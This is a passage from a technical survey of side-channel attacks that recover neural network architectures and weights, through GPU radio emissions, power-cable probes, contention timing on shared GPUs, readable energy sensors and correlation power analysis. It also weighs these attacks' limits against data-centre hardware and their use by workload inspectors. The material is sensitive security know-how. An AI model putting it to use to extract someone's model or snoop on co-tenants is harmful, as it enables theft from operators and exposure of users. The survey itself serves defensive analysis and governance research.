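The near field of a chip 2.5 cm across, emitting at 2.5 GHz (a wavelength of 12 cm), ends within a couple of centimetres. For antennas that are large compared with the wavelength, the near field ends at a distance R = 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the emitter and λ is the wavelength. For this chip, R is 2 × 2.5² / 12, or about 1 cm. For emitters much smaller than the wavelength, engineers often use λ/2π instead, which gives about 2 cm here.

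But the signal may come from other parts of the card. Xiao and colleagues identified voltage regulators and memory circuits as sources, and these sit around the processor on a consumer graphics card. The wiring between these parts can also act as an antenna. If the emitter is a circuit board 25 cm long, D is ten times larger and R is a hundred times larger, a little over a metre. An antenna half a metre from the card could then be well outside the chip's near field but not yet in the board's far field. Waves travel outward at that distance, but their strength does not yet follow the simple far-field rule. Whether a measurement made less than a metre away is in the far field therefore depends on which part emitted the signal.

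*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that during AI work, a GPU's current varies mostly at frequencies below 20 kHz. A 20 kHz radio wave is 15 km long, and a graphics card is far too small to radiate it well, so a sensor that measures the current directly has to be close to the wires.

The same slow pattern can travel much further if it changes the strength of a faster signal, called a carrier, that the card already radiates. Attacks from across the room use a carrier, while attacks on the power cable measure the slow pattern directly.

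### A few millimetres from the power cable

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. A GPU runs a network in steps, such as a convolution (which slides small filters over an image) followed by an activation function. Many cores share the work of each step, and all must finish before the next begins. The current drops sharply while they wait. These drops mark the boundaries between steps, and the shape of the signal between them depends on the kind of operation.

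The team trained a neural network to label each moment of a recording with the operation in progress. Other networks then estimated the dimensions of each layer from its part of the signal. Separate estimates can contradict each other, because the output of one layer has to fit the input of the next, so a final calculation adjusted them until they could form a working network. The method handled networks as deep as ResNet-101, which has 101 layers. Earlier physical attacks had dealt with networks of fewer than about 20 layers on much simpler chips.

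The attacker in this experiment has to submit a batch of inputs whose size they know to the victim's system. The batch must be large enough to keep the GPU's cores busy, and 64 to 96 images were enough for standard image networks. The attacker also needs a similar GPU to practise on.

Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the kind of operation, not the numbers involved. The cable carries current for the whole card, so any one multiplication has a tiny effect on the total. The signal is good enough to identify an architecture, but the experiment gives no reason to think that a cheap sensor on the cable could recover weights.

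### Through an office wall

In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues moved the antenna outside the computer. They used the clock that times the card's memory as a carrier. On the card they tested, an Nvidia RTX 2080, the useful emission was at 1,700 MHz, one-eighth of the memory's data rate. Its strength changed whenever the GPU read or wrote data.

Different types of layer use the memory differently, so their signals differ. A convolution began with intense oscillations and ended with a gap, while batch normalisation, which rescales values, produced tall spikes close together. Liang and colleagues identified each layer from the shape of its signal and estimated its size from its duration. Designers of image networks mostly choose a layer's settings from a short list, with filters usually three, five or seven pixels wide. The attacker therefore only has to find the most likely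 entry on that list, rather than consider every possible combination. This shortcut would fail for an unusual design.

Card makers already blur this signal, though their aim is to prevent radio interference. They make the clock's frequency vary slightly so that the card does not emit strongly at one frequency. But the variation follows a repeating pattern, which an attacker with the same type of card can learn and correct for. In one recording, made two metres away through an office wall, the layers were barely recognisable before the correction and much clearer after it. An operator therefore learns little about whether its machines leak from knowing that they comply with the rules on radio interference.

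Liang and colleagues claim a range of several metres. They focus on a few case studies, including image networks from the VGG and ResNet families, so their experiment shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed on a network the attacker had never seen.

### ModelSpy

Xiao and colleagues tested that much more thoroughly with their system, ModelSpy. They describe the signal as a simple product:

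received signal = carrier × memory activity

Memory activity jumps when a layer starts reading or writing data and drops when it stops. A receiver removes the carrier signal, leaving these changes. When the team compared them with a log of the card's memory traffic, the large rises and falls matched, although other activity on the card caused small differences.

The memory clocks of the five cards ran above 6 GHz, beyond the receiver's limit, but the emissions spread over such a wide band that the same computation was visible anywhere from 5 to 6 GHz. The team chose 5 GHz, just outside the band that Wi-Fi normally uses.

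Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to interpret the signals, using examples of other networks running. They created 2,820 architectures with between 2 and 152 layers. Labelling radio recordings by hand is slow, so for 2,300 of the architectures they used logs of memory traffic, which Nvidia's software can record and label automatically. They then adjusted the system with radio recordings of another 260 architectures and kept the last 260 for testing. None of the test architectures had been used to train ModelSpy, though most of their building blocks had appeared in the training data.

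The five consumer cards were the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. Averaged over them, ModelSpy had two headline results:

- 97.6% for layer segmentation, the share of moments in a recording that it labelled with the right type of layer.
- 94.0% for hyperparameters, the settings of each layer, such as the size of its filters.

The antenna was normally one metre from the computer, so these figures do not describe the attack at its maximum range of six metres. A recording took 0.12 seconds on average, and the equipment fitted in a 20-litre backpack.

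Layer segmentation overstates ModelSpy's accuracy, because long layers count for more than short ones and ModelSpy makes more mistakes on short ones. A stricter test counts the layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the recovered list into the true one. On average this was 14% of the length of the list, and for ResNet-101 it was 20%. Errors in the settings also add up. If ModelSpy has a 94% chance of getting each setting right, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 50 settings all right is only about 5%.

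An approximate architecture can still be useful. The team rebuilt four image classifiers from their emissions and trained the copies on the same data as the originals. The copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. The team also used reconstructed architectures to design altered images that would fool the victim's network. On one set of images, this raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points compared with using a mix of standard architectures. But ModelSpy recovers no weights, so the copies' accuracy came from the new training, which a thief could do only with suitable data. Mistakes in the architecture would also matter more to a thief who wanted to use it as a first step towards the weights.

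#### Distance and walls

Xiao and colleagues tested the effects of distance and walls on one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, using 100 unfamiliar architectures for each condition. At five metres, layer segmentation was still 86.7% and accuracy for settings was 81.7%. At seven metres, segmentation fell to 42.3%.

In open space, the power that an antenna receives falls with the square of the distance, so it only roughly halves between five and seven metres. ModelSpy probably does worse at seven metres because the signal at five was already close to the weakest it could use. If so, an antenna that collected twice as much power should do about as well at seven metres as the original did at five. Xiao and colleagues also report a preliminary test in which a dish antenna worked at more than ten metres, though they give no accuracy for it. Six metres is therefore best understood as the range of one set of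 portable equipment.

Working at 50 metres instead of five would take an antenna with about a hundred times the collecting area. ModelSpy's square panel would have to grow from 20 cm to two metres across. Someone could hide an antenna that size in a van or behind an office window, but not in a backpack. This calculation assumes a clear path and no competing signals.

Walls made little difference:

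| Between antenna and computer | Layer segmentation | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |

These figures come from the chart in Xiao and colleagues' article. The article's text gives segmentation only as "above 90.1%" in all conditions. That is consistent with the chart, but 90.1% matches none of the charted values and may be a mistake. Either way, an ordinary wall provides little protection.

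#### The need to rehearse

ModelSpy lost more accuracy on unfamiliar equipment than through any of the walls. Its average segmentation accuracy was between 85% and 92% on an unfamiliar card of the same generation, and about 70% on a card of a different generation. Unfamiliar software also reduced accuracy. A version trained on networks running in PyTorch, a popular software package for neural networks, scored only 66.9% on networks running in TensorFlow, a rival package. Training on both brought the score back to 95%.

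An attacker therefore has to find out what hardware and software the victim uses, or prepare for several possibilities. Preparing for a common graphics card is easy because anyone can buy one. Data-centre accelerators are far more expensive, but the attacker may not need one for long. Most of ModelSpy's training examples were memory logs, which an attacker could perhaps collect on a rented accelerator without being near it. Only the final adjustment requires an antenna beside the same kind of hardware as the victim's. A large AI company's own serving software would be harder to prepare for, since outsiders cannot download it.

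### From one desktop to a data hall

There seem to be no published measurements of radio emissions from data-centre accelerators in working racks, and no published case of anyone recovering a model's architecture from such emissions. Chip makers or intelligence agencies may have unpublished measurements. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, a page about a current project at a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes an advanced data-centre GPU with an electromagnetic probe near the chip and an oscilloscope on the power supply. This setup could show what such a chip emits at close range, but not what an antenna would pick up outside a rack. For now, any estimate of the risk to a data hall has to rely on experiments on desktop computers.

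#### Different memory

Data-centre accelerators differ from the cards in these experiments. A consumer card has separate memory chips around the processor, while accelerators such as Nvidia's H200 have stacks of memory inside the same package as the processor, with much shorter connections that run at lower speeds. Short wires generally radiate less, and a carrier from this memory would appear at different frequencies. But these accelerators use several times as much power as the cards ModelSpy tested, so their voltage regulators may radiate more. Without measurements, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

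#### Many identical machines

The number of accelerators is probably a bigger obstacle. A probe 1 cm from its target and 10 cm from the next chip picks up the neighbour's signal a thousand times more weakly, if both fields fade with the cube of the distance. An antenna five metres away is practically the same distance from both chips. If 64 accelerators emit equally strongly, the target supplies less than 2% of the power the antenna receives.

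A directional antenna is of limited help because its beam covers too wide an area. The beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so a 20 cm panel has a beam of about 0.3 radians. At a distance of five metres, that beam is 1.5 metres wide and takes in more than one rack. To single out a 10 cm area from the same distance, the antenna would have to be about three metres wide. An attacker could get the same result by spacing out several smaller antennas and combining their signals. Xiao and colleagues propose using several antennas but did not test the idea.

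An attacker could also average many recordings. If the other 63 signals behaved like random noise, averaging 64 recordings would reduce that noise to about the level of the target's signal. At 0.12 seconds each, the recordings would take less than eight seconds. But the attacker would have to know when each computation started to line them up. The neighbours may also be running the same model as the target. Their signals would then resemble the target's but be out of step with it, so they would not be random noise and averaging could not easily separate them.

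#### One model on several accelerators

Dividing a large language model among several accelerators could make it either harder or easier to extract, depending on how the company divides it. If each accelerator holds different layers, the attacker has to separate several signals and put the pieces in order. If the accelerators instead share the work of every layer, their memory activity rises and falls together, and the group may act like a single, stronger emitter. The attacker would still have to work out how many accelerators were sharing each layer, but there are only a few common choices.

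#### Metal racks

Desktop computers and server racks both put metal around the hardware. Sheet metal blocks radio waves well, and a 6 cm wave does not pass easily through ventilation holes a few millimetres wide, but it can escape through larger gaps and along cables that leave the rack. The tests with wood, glass and concrete do not show how well a rack would block the signal, because none of those materials blocks radio waves as metal does. A rack with solid doors and carefully sealed openings is a partial shield, while an open frame blocks very little.

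#### Mixed requests

ModelSpy's tests passed one batch of inputs at a time through a network. Software that serves commercial language models instead adds and removes customers' requests at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). The changing workload would particularly hinder an attacker who estimates a layer's size from how long it takes to run.

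The speed at which a model runs is a further difficulty. ModelSpy reduces its recordings to 10,000 samples a second before analysing them. If a language model with 80 layers produces a word every 20 milliseconds, each layer takes a quarter of a millisecond, so only two or three samples cover all of the layer's separate operations. An attacker could keep more samples, but would also keep more of the noise that the reduction removes.

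Language models are easier to extract in another respect, because most consist of one type of block repeated many times, and every request passes through the same blocks in the same order. An attacker who can read one block and count the repetitions has learned much of the architecture, and a busy service provides millions of chances to try. ModelSpy did fairly well on variants of BERT, an older and smaller language model. The list of layers it recovered needed corrections of about 9% of its length. Xiao and colleagues also show signals from Llama, a more recent family of language models, and think their method could extend to it, but they did not measure how accurately it would recover Llama's architecture.

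These differences make it unlikely that someone could carry ModelSpy's backpack past a data hall and get similar results. The strongest reason is that signals from identical accelerators overlap, a problem that a bigger antenna or a longer recording does not fully solve. But nobody has published an experiment that tests this prediction.

An operator could test this on its own premises by running a known model, recording from the nearest place an outsider could stand, and checking whether the recording changes when the model does. If it doesn't change, the result would rule out only attacks with similar equipment, but it would be better evidence than anything now public. The same test could show whether a small, isolated group of accelerators is more exposed than a full hall, which seems likely because fewer nearby machines would mask its signals.

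### What the power supply reveals

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre accelerator, and recorded 930 five-second traces of its current while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. They were testing whether inspectors could use the current to work out what a chip was doing, not trying to steal a model. Governments may one day agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, and inspectors would then need to check an operator's chips without trusting the operator.

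The classifier distinguished training, inference (ordinary use of a trained model) and unrelated work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were missing from its training examples. Training stood out mainly because the current dips when the chip updates the weights, probably because the chip spends most of that time waiting for its memory. The result shows that a data-centre accelerator leaks information through its power supply, as consumer cards do. However, distinguishing three kinds of work is far easier than listing the layers of a model.

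Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a stricter check on the same type of accelerator. The operator declares what work the chip will do, and the inspector records the current during that work. A program trained on these recordings then flags any other work. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. From 23.4 hours of recordings, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared work, the program detected all 188 training episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

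An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson found that training and ordinary non-AI calculations received similar scores, so an alarm did not show which had caused it. The program revealed nothing about the model's layers or weights, but it was not designed to. Maia and colleagues had already read layers from the cable of a consumer card, and someone may be able to do the same with an H200. Kimpson's experiment used a single accelerator and a small model of 168 million weights, so it does not show how well the method would work on a large cluster.

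Two of Kimpson's findings suggest that a thief would have trouble with rehearsal here too:

- The signal changed from day to day. A reference that Kimpson made from about four minutes of text generation wrongly flagged 11% of the rest of the same run, but 29% of text generation on other days.
- Classifiers did not transfer reliably. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two, and Kimpson tried both on the new recordings. One missed a hidden training run completely. The other caught it, but mistook all prompt reading for training.

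Power measurements also lose detail further from the chip. Kimpson and colleagues considered a meter on a rack or where power enters a building, which they expect to take about ten readings a second. The equipment between the meter and the chips smooths out fast changes, and the power used by other machines dilutes the rest of the signal. Large training runs may still be visible, because thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. In simulations, the team's method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They had no recordings from a real facility, and their basic simulation assumed that the equipment did not smooth the signal.

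A meter like that is far too slow to reveal a model's architecture. It would take about one reading in the time ModelSpy takes to record every layer of a network. A spy could install a faster meter, but the power equipment would still have smoothed the signal and mixed it with the demand of other machines. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, 2026) treats the link between GPU workloads and power infrastructure as a vulnerability in its own right, so operators may have other reasons to watch it. A rival could perhaps use a distant power meter to detect when a company had begun a large training run, but the readings would be little help in copying the resulting model.

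## Attacks that need no one near the machine

Software can measure some side channels from inside the machine, so an attacker doesn't always need an antenna or a probe. Someone who rents part of a server can run a program on it from another country. That program can time the hardware it shares with the victim, or read sensors that the manufacturer built in. Researchers have used these methods to identify neural networks and, on ordinary processors, to recover architectures almost perfectly, but they have not recovered the full weights of a large model.

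### Spying by waiting

Two programs that need the same part of a computer at the same moment have to take turns. Engineers call this contention, and a spy program can exploit it as follows:

1. The spy repeats a small task that uses the shared part, such as copying 256 bytes from one GPU to another, and times each copy.
2. While the victim leaves the part alone, the copies all take about the same time.
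3. When the victim uses the part, the spy's copy has to wait and takes longer.
4. The list of times becomes a trace of the victim's activity, much like a recording from an antenna.
5. The attacker compares this trace with traces of known models, recorded beforehand on similar hardware.

The spy never sees the victim's data. It learns when the victim used the shared part, and roughly how much.

In another version, the spy fills a small shared store with its own entries, waits, and checks which ones the victim has pushed out. Jin, Guo and Zhang did this on Nvidia GPUs shared between virtual machines, the software-based computers that cloud companies rent to customers. They used the store where a GPU keeps recently used memory addresses to carry out two attacks from one virtual machine on another.

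### The links between GPUs

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, on a server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. The spy and the victim ran on different GPUs in the same system, and the spy had no administrator rights. Even a four-byte transfer by the victim could delay the spy's copy by more than 10%.

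The spy had to work out which of 18 programs the victim was running. Ten trained neural networks and eight simulated molecules. When the victim used two GPUs, the best classifier scored about 97% on Google's machine and 83% on the other from timing alone. Guessing would score about 6%. When the victim used eight GPUs, the score fell to 73% on Google's machine but hardly changed on the other.

Recognising one of 18 known programs is much easier than working out an unknown architecture, and Zhang and colleagues left recovering the settings of individual layers to future work. Their GPUs were also several generations old.

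They also found a leak between virtual machines that each had their own GPUs. On Google's machines, an unused NVLink connection still joined those GPUs. The spy couldn't compete for the link, so timing revealed nothing. But Nvidia's performance counters, which keep totals of hardware activity, included the other side's traffic. Nvidia had released an update that can restrict access to the counters, but a cloud customer can get around it by installing an older driver on their own virtual machine. The spy used the counters to tell which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing, with a score above 88%. The result shows that renting a whole GPU does not guarantee isolation, although the victim wasn't running a neural network in this test.

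### Inside a divided GPU

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one data-centre GPU into as many as seven parts. Each part has its own processing units, memory and share of the cache, so that several customers can use the chip without affecting each other.

Gu, Levine and colleagues found in *Behind Bars* that the parts of an H100 do affect each other. When a program starts a new task on the GPU, the hardware issues a memory barrier, which makes later memory operations wait for earlier ones. A barrier in one part slows certain memory reads in the other parts by about 0.7%. A small language model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, started about 19,000 tasks to answer one prompt. The timing of these tasks differs from model to model, so a spy in another part of the chip can recognise which model is running.

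A spy with an ordinary user's access could use three-second traces to tell 20 language models apart, with a score of 94%. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the spy also got the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. The counting worked only because the model handled one request at a time. If it had handled several together, the spy could have seen the answers' lengths but not which request each belonged to.

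Gu and colleagues expect that services with many users are less likely to divide their GPUs, because they need all of the hardware. Nvidia told them its newer Blackwell chips isolate the parts better. But newer chips aren't always safer. The attack on language models fails on the older A100, because starting a task there doesn't trigger a barrier. The A100 had a different leak, through its store of memory addresses, and Nvidia says it closed that leak in the H100's generation.

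*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two more leaks in the GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. The hardware counts how often the GPU reads each block of the processor's memory, and the driver moves busy blocks into the GPU's own memory. All parts of a divided GPU share the counters and the driver, so one customer's work can delay the movement of another's blocks. From these delays, the team identified language models with about 90% accuracy and estimated prompt lengths with an average error of about five tokens.

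Nvidia replied that the leak is too coarse to count as a security issue, and that customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their attack does not need them to. Nvidia is right that nobody could copy a model this way. But customers who choose a divided GPU for its isolation may still object to a stranger learning which model they use and how long their prompts are.

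An older way of sharing a GPU, in which customers take turns using the whole chip, reveals more. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack called Leaky DNN that recovered the dimensions of a network's layers from delays when the GPU switched between programs.

### Separate GPUs that share memory

Giving each customer a whole GPU, without NVLink, removes most of these shared parts. But the GPUs may still share a memory controller, the circuit that handles requests to the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that this sharing can be enough for a spy.

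The spy program repeatedly reads its own area of main memory from one GPU. When the victim's GPU writes to main memory, the hardware looks up where each piece of data should go, and these lookups also use main memory. Writing to many places needs more lookups, which slows the spy's reads. If the victim writes at the same speed to one small area, the spy's reads hardly slow down.

The team tested five language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on servers with recent Nvidia workstation and server GPUs. The spy had no special privileges and sent the models no requests. It estimated the length of each answer from how long the delays lasted. When the researchers fixed the lengths in advance, the estimates ranked the answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. When they left the lengths up to the model, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

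The spy could sometimes also tell whether a model had refused a request, because refusals are often short. Its accuracy reached 95.5% on the smallest model. On a model with 14 billion parameters, it was 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed. The method did not work on Mistral-7B, which answered the forbidden requests at full length.

In these results, the spy learned something about users but nothing about the model's architecture or weights, and the attack depends on unusual conditions. The victim has to keep part of its model in main memory, so that its GPU writes there steadily. Requests have to arrive more than a second apart, and even then the spy could separate them in only six of nine runs on the three larger models. Song and colleagues also tried the attack on a standard serving system, vLLM with LMCache, but the spy did no better than chance, even when the system handled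 48 requests at once. A busy commercial service is therefore a poor target for this attack.

### Sensors that software can read

Many processors estimate their own energy use so that software can manage it. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used these readings to recover the architectures of models running on Intel processors. The spy program ran on the same computer as the victim and took about 1,000 readings a second. The attack first divided this trace of readings into the model's layers. The size of a layer's mark on the trace is roughly proportional to the arithmetic the layer does, so the team could estimate details such as the number of filters.

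The system was trained on 10,000 architectures and tested on 1,152 others, and needed only one trace of each. The recovered lists of layers were 99.75% accurate, judged by how many corrections they needed, and the score for the layers' settings was 99.6%. These figures are much better than ModelSpy's, but the victim's model ran on a CPU rather than a GPU.

Linux stopped ordinary users from reading these values after an earlier attack. Gao and colleagues found that programs in Docker containers, a common way to package software and keep programs apart, could still read them, as could customers on some of Amazon's cloud machines. The team told Docker in July 2023, and Docker acknowledged the problem and prepared a fix. But blocking one sensor doesn't help much if another follows the same activity, and the team got similar results from the processor's clock frequency, which ordinary users could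 still read.

GPUs report their power use too. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that used Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, without special privileges, to distinguish between types of image network. It recommends that operators restrict access to the tool or limit how often programs can use it.

### What they reveal about the weights

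Timing usually reveals little about weights, because an ordinary layer does the same work whatever their values. Intel's matrix unit, AMX, is a partial exception, because its speed depends on the numbers it multiplies. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that 1,000 multiplications took about 54,000 clock cycles when none of the numbers were zero, and about 39,000 when all of them were. They used this difference to identify which weights in a small network were zero.

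The attacker is an ordinary user on the victim's server who can also send inputs to the model. The attacker sends a random pattern of zeros and other numbers, then the reverse pattern, and keeps whichever took longer. If a weight is zero, the matching input doesn't affect the time, so that input is zero in about half of the slower patterns. If the weight isn't zero, the input is non-zero in more than half of them.

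Dizani and colleagues took 50 minutes to correctly sort all 64 weights of a one-layer network into zero and nonzero. At that rate, sorting a billion weights would take nearly 1,500 years, and the attacker would still not know the values of the nonzero weights. The method is also of little use against models in which few weights are exactly zero. The result supports Rakin's advice on Computer Architecture Today to look for coarse facts about weights, but the network was much smaller than a model worth stealing.

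*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes a software attack that went further, using a processor's energy readings to extract all the parameters of a model inside SGX, a protected area on Intel processors. The readings revealed when the ReLU activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, switched on. Someone who knows which inputs make a neuron switch can calculate its weights. But this has to work for every neuron, and many large language models use smoother functions that have no sharp switch. The attack shows that software can recover weights in principle, but it is weak evidence that anyone could recover billions of them.

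A rough guide to how much a shared part could leak comes from covert channels, in which a program on the victim's side deliberately sends data to the spy by creating contention. An unwitting victim would normally leak much less. Ignoring errors, the speeds that researchers reached imply these times:

| Shared part | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 70,590 | 0.004 seconds | 3.6 years |
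| GH200 memory counters | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 30 years |
| H100 memory barriers | 1,570 | 0.2 seconds | 160 years |
| Main memory | 20 | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |

Even with help from inside, an attacker would need years to get a large model out through one of these channels, but only seconds to get out a key. The program sending the key would first have to obtain it, so the attacker would already have broken into the victim's system.

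### Dedicated machines

A company with leading models can keep strangers off its machines and stop ordinary programs from reading the sensors. Keeping strangers off is a very good defence against an outside customer, because a spy program has to run somewhere on the victim's hardware. It also protects against worse attacks than side channels. *GPUBreach*, from heise online, reports that researchers have flipped bits in a GPU's memory and could then read any part of it, which would include the weights of a model stored there.

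The whole machine has to be dedicated, though, because the NVLink and main-memory attacks both worked between separate GPUs. Even then, an employee who can run jobs on a cluster but has no permission to open the weights is in much the same position as a co-tenant, and so is malicious code hidden in a software package the company installs.

Restricting sensors is a weaker defence on its own. Customers could get round Nvidia's limits with an older driver, containers exposed readings that Linux had blocked, and most of the timing attacks need no sensor. Restrictions help most when the operator controls every driver and container on the machine, which is easier if the machine has no outside customers.

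Sharing remains common where a customer doesn't need a whole server. Cloud companies rent out single GPUs and parts of GPUs, and Amazon, Google and Alibaba offer ordinary processors for running neural networks. Universities and companies share clusters among their own users. Many of the models on these shared machines are small or publicly available, so the risk is mainly to a company that runs its own unusual model on rented hardware.

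Nvidia also plans to let customers run confidential computing on parts of a divided GPU. Confidential computing uses hardware to encrypt and isolate a workload so that the machine's operator can't read it. Gu and colleagues could not test this combination because Nvidia had not yet released the driver. If the leak they found remains, customers who chose this option for secrecy could still reveal which model they run.

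### Malware on the management controller

Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that operators use to restart the machine, update it and check its power and temperature. The operating system's limits on sensor access don't apply to the controller, so malware on it could give a distant attacker some power readings, even from a dedicated machine.

There seems to be no published case of anyone extracting a model this way, and the readings are probably too infrequent. Controllers typically update their power readings about once a second, while DeepTheft used 1,000 readings a second. One reading a second could show when a server was busy, but not the layers of a network. Depending on the server's design, malware might be able to read the power circuits directly and more often. An operator could test this on its own machines.

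An attacker who controls the management controller may also be able to replace the main machine's firmware and then copy the weights through ordinary software intrusion, in which case the power readings add little. They matter more under confidential computing, which is meant to keep the weights secret even from someone with full control of the machine's software. The attack on SGX shows why this protection may not be enough, since encrypting a model's memory does not hide how much power the processor uses.

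## Recovering weights, and how the effort grows with model size

Running a stolen model requires its weights, and timing attacks on shared machines reveal very little about them. Attackers with a sensor near the chip have used correlation power analysis to recover thousands of weights from small GPU boards, but a large language model has billions or even trillions. Whether the method could copy a model that large depends on how the effort grows with model size and on whether the signal is good enough for the attack to succeed at all.

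### Guessing one weight

In correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses values for a secret weight and keeps the one whose predicted signal best matches the recordings. The method suits neural networks because the chip multiplies each weight by an input that the attacker may know.

Suppose a secret weight is 5, and the attacker knows only that it is 3, 5 or 7. The attacker feeds in five inputs and measures the signal as the chip stores the product of each input and the weight. On many chips, the signal grows with the number of ones in the stored number's binary form, so the attacker counts the ones that each guess would produce. For an input of 9, the guess 5 gives 45, or 101101 in binary, which has four ones.

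| Input | Measured signal | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if it is 5 | Ones if it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 39 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 41 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 13 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Correlation with the signal** | | **0.02** | **0.99** | **0.14** |

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, from around 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. The measurements in this made-up example are slightly noisy, but the guess of 5 still has by far the highest correlation. A real attack works the same way, with thousands of guesses and far more recordings.

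If 10 were also a possible guess, it would tie with 5, because doubling a number only adds a zero to the end of its binary form. Horváth and colleagues explain that attackers can do better by targeting the running sum. A layer multiplies many inputs by many weights and adds up the products, replacing the old total with a new one each time. The signal then depends on how many bits flip, and adding 45 to a known total usually flips a different number of bits from adding 90. But the attacker has to know the old total, so they normally recover the weights in order.

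Recovering a weight takes few recordings on a simple chip. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used a related method that learns from practice recordings what the signal looks like for each number of 1 bits. They recovered all 32 bits of one weight on a microcontroller in 99% of trials with 171 recordings, and in every trial with 263 or more. A 32-bit number has over four billion possible values, so they started with coarse guesses and refined the most promising ones.

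The conditions were very favourable to the attacker. The chip ran at only 7.37 MHz, and the team had made 50,000 practice recordings on the same board it then attacked. The network had just 67 weights, and the team recovered the first, which it chose because the attacker supplies that weight's input directly. The inputs to later layers depend on earlier weights, so the attacker usually needs to recover those weights to know the inputs.

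### Why parallel hardware blurs the signal

A microcontroller does one multiplication at a time, while a GPU does thousands at once, and a sensor picks up the combined signal from all of the GPU's multiplications. If 100 units contribute equally and independently, the right guess for one of them explains a hundredth of the variation in the total. Its correlation with the total signal falls from 1 to 0.1, and the attacker needs roughly 100 times as many traces.

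The problem can be worse if the units are not independent. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) examines designs in which many units multiply the same input by different weights at the same moment. All the signals then depend on that input, and a wrong guess at a weight can match the total signal better than the right one. Collecting more traces doesn't solve this, because they only give a more precise measurement of the same misleading total.

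In simulations without noise, the attack failed once about 15 units worked in parallel. On a real chip, which the team ran at a slow 1 MHz to get clean measurements, the attack succeeded with about 20,000 traces against a single unit but failed against eight units even after 100,000. Brosch and colleagues conclude that an attacker facing more parallel units needs a probe close enough to pick up only a few of them.

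That is a serious obstacle for anyone who can measure only a server's power cable or its radio emissions. But the finding applies to only one arrangement of the hardware. GPUs also multiply the same weight by many different inputs at once, and an attacker who accounts for this can use some of the parallel work.

### BarraCUDA

In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues attacked an image-recognition network on two of Nvidia's Jetson boards. They removed the metal heatsinks and found that a probe beside the chip, between components of the power supply, picked up a good enough signal.

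The Jetson Nano stored weights as 16-bit numbers. The team assumed that each weight was between −5 and 5, which left about 35,000 possible values. Some weights took far more traces to recover than others, but the 20 million that the team recorded in ten days were enough for every weight it tried. The Jetson Orin Nano used 8-bit weights, which have only 256 possible values. Recovering them took 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most, all recorded within a day.

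The Orin Nano posed a different problem because it adds four products to the running sum at once. Each new total therefore depends on four secret weights, which have more than four billion possible combinations. The team got around this by setting three of the four inputs to zero, so that only one weight affected the total. An attacker can do this in the first layer, where the inputs come from outside the model. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, and the team recovered no weights there.

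Horvath and colleagues suggest two ways to reach deeper layers. An attacker could wait for recordings in which the right values happen to be zero, which is fairly common because ReLU produces many zeros. The attacker could also calculate images that would produce zeros where they are needed. They did not show that either method works in practice.

A busier GPU was not much harder to attack. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images at once instead of one, it had about 14 times as many threads (parallel strands of work) to run, but 500,000 traces were still enough. The chip can run only a limited number of threads at once, so the extra work mostly made each recording longer. Data-centre GPUs run many more threads at once, so this result may not apply to them.

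For the Jetson Nano's 16-bit weights, the team expects that recovering more layers would not take more traces, because the method requires no assumptions about the inputs to each layer. For the Orin Nano's 8-bit weights, it expects that more traces would be needed, because the attacker would have to test billions of combinations in the deeper layers. However, simulations by Qaiss and colleagues using 16-bit numbers suggest that deeper layers take more traces at that precision too.

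### Kraken with a probe on the chip

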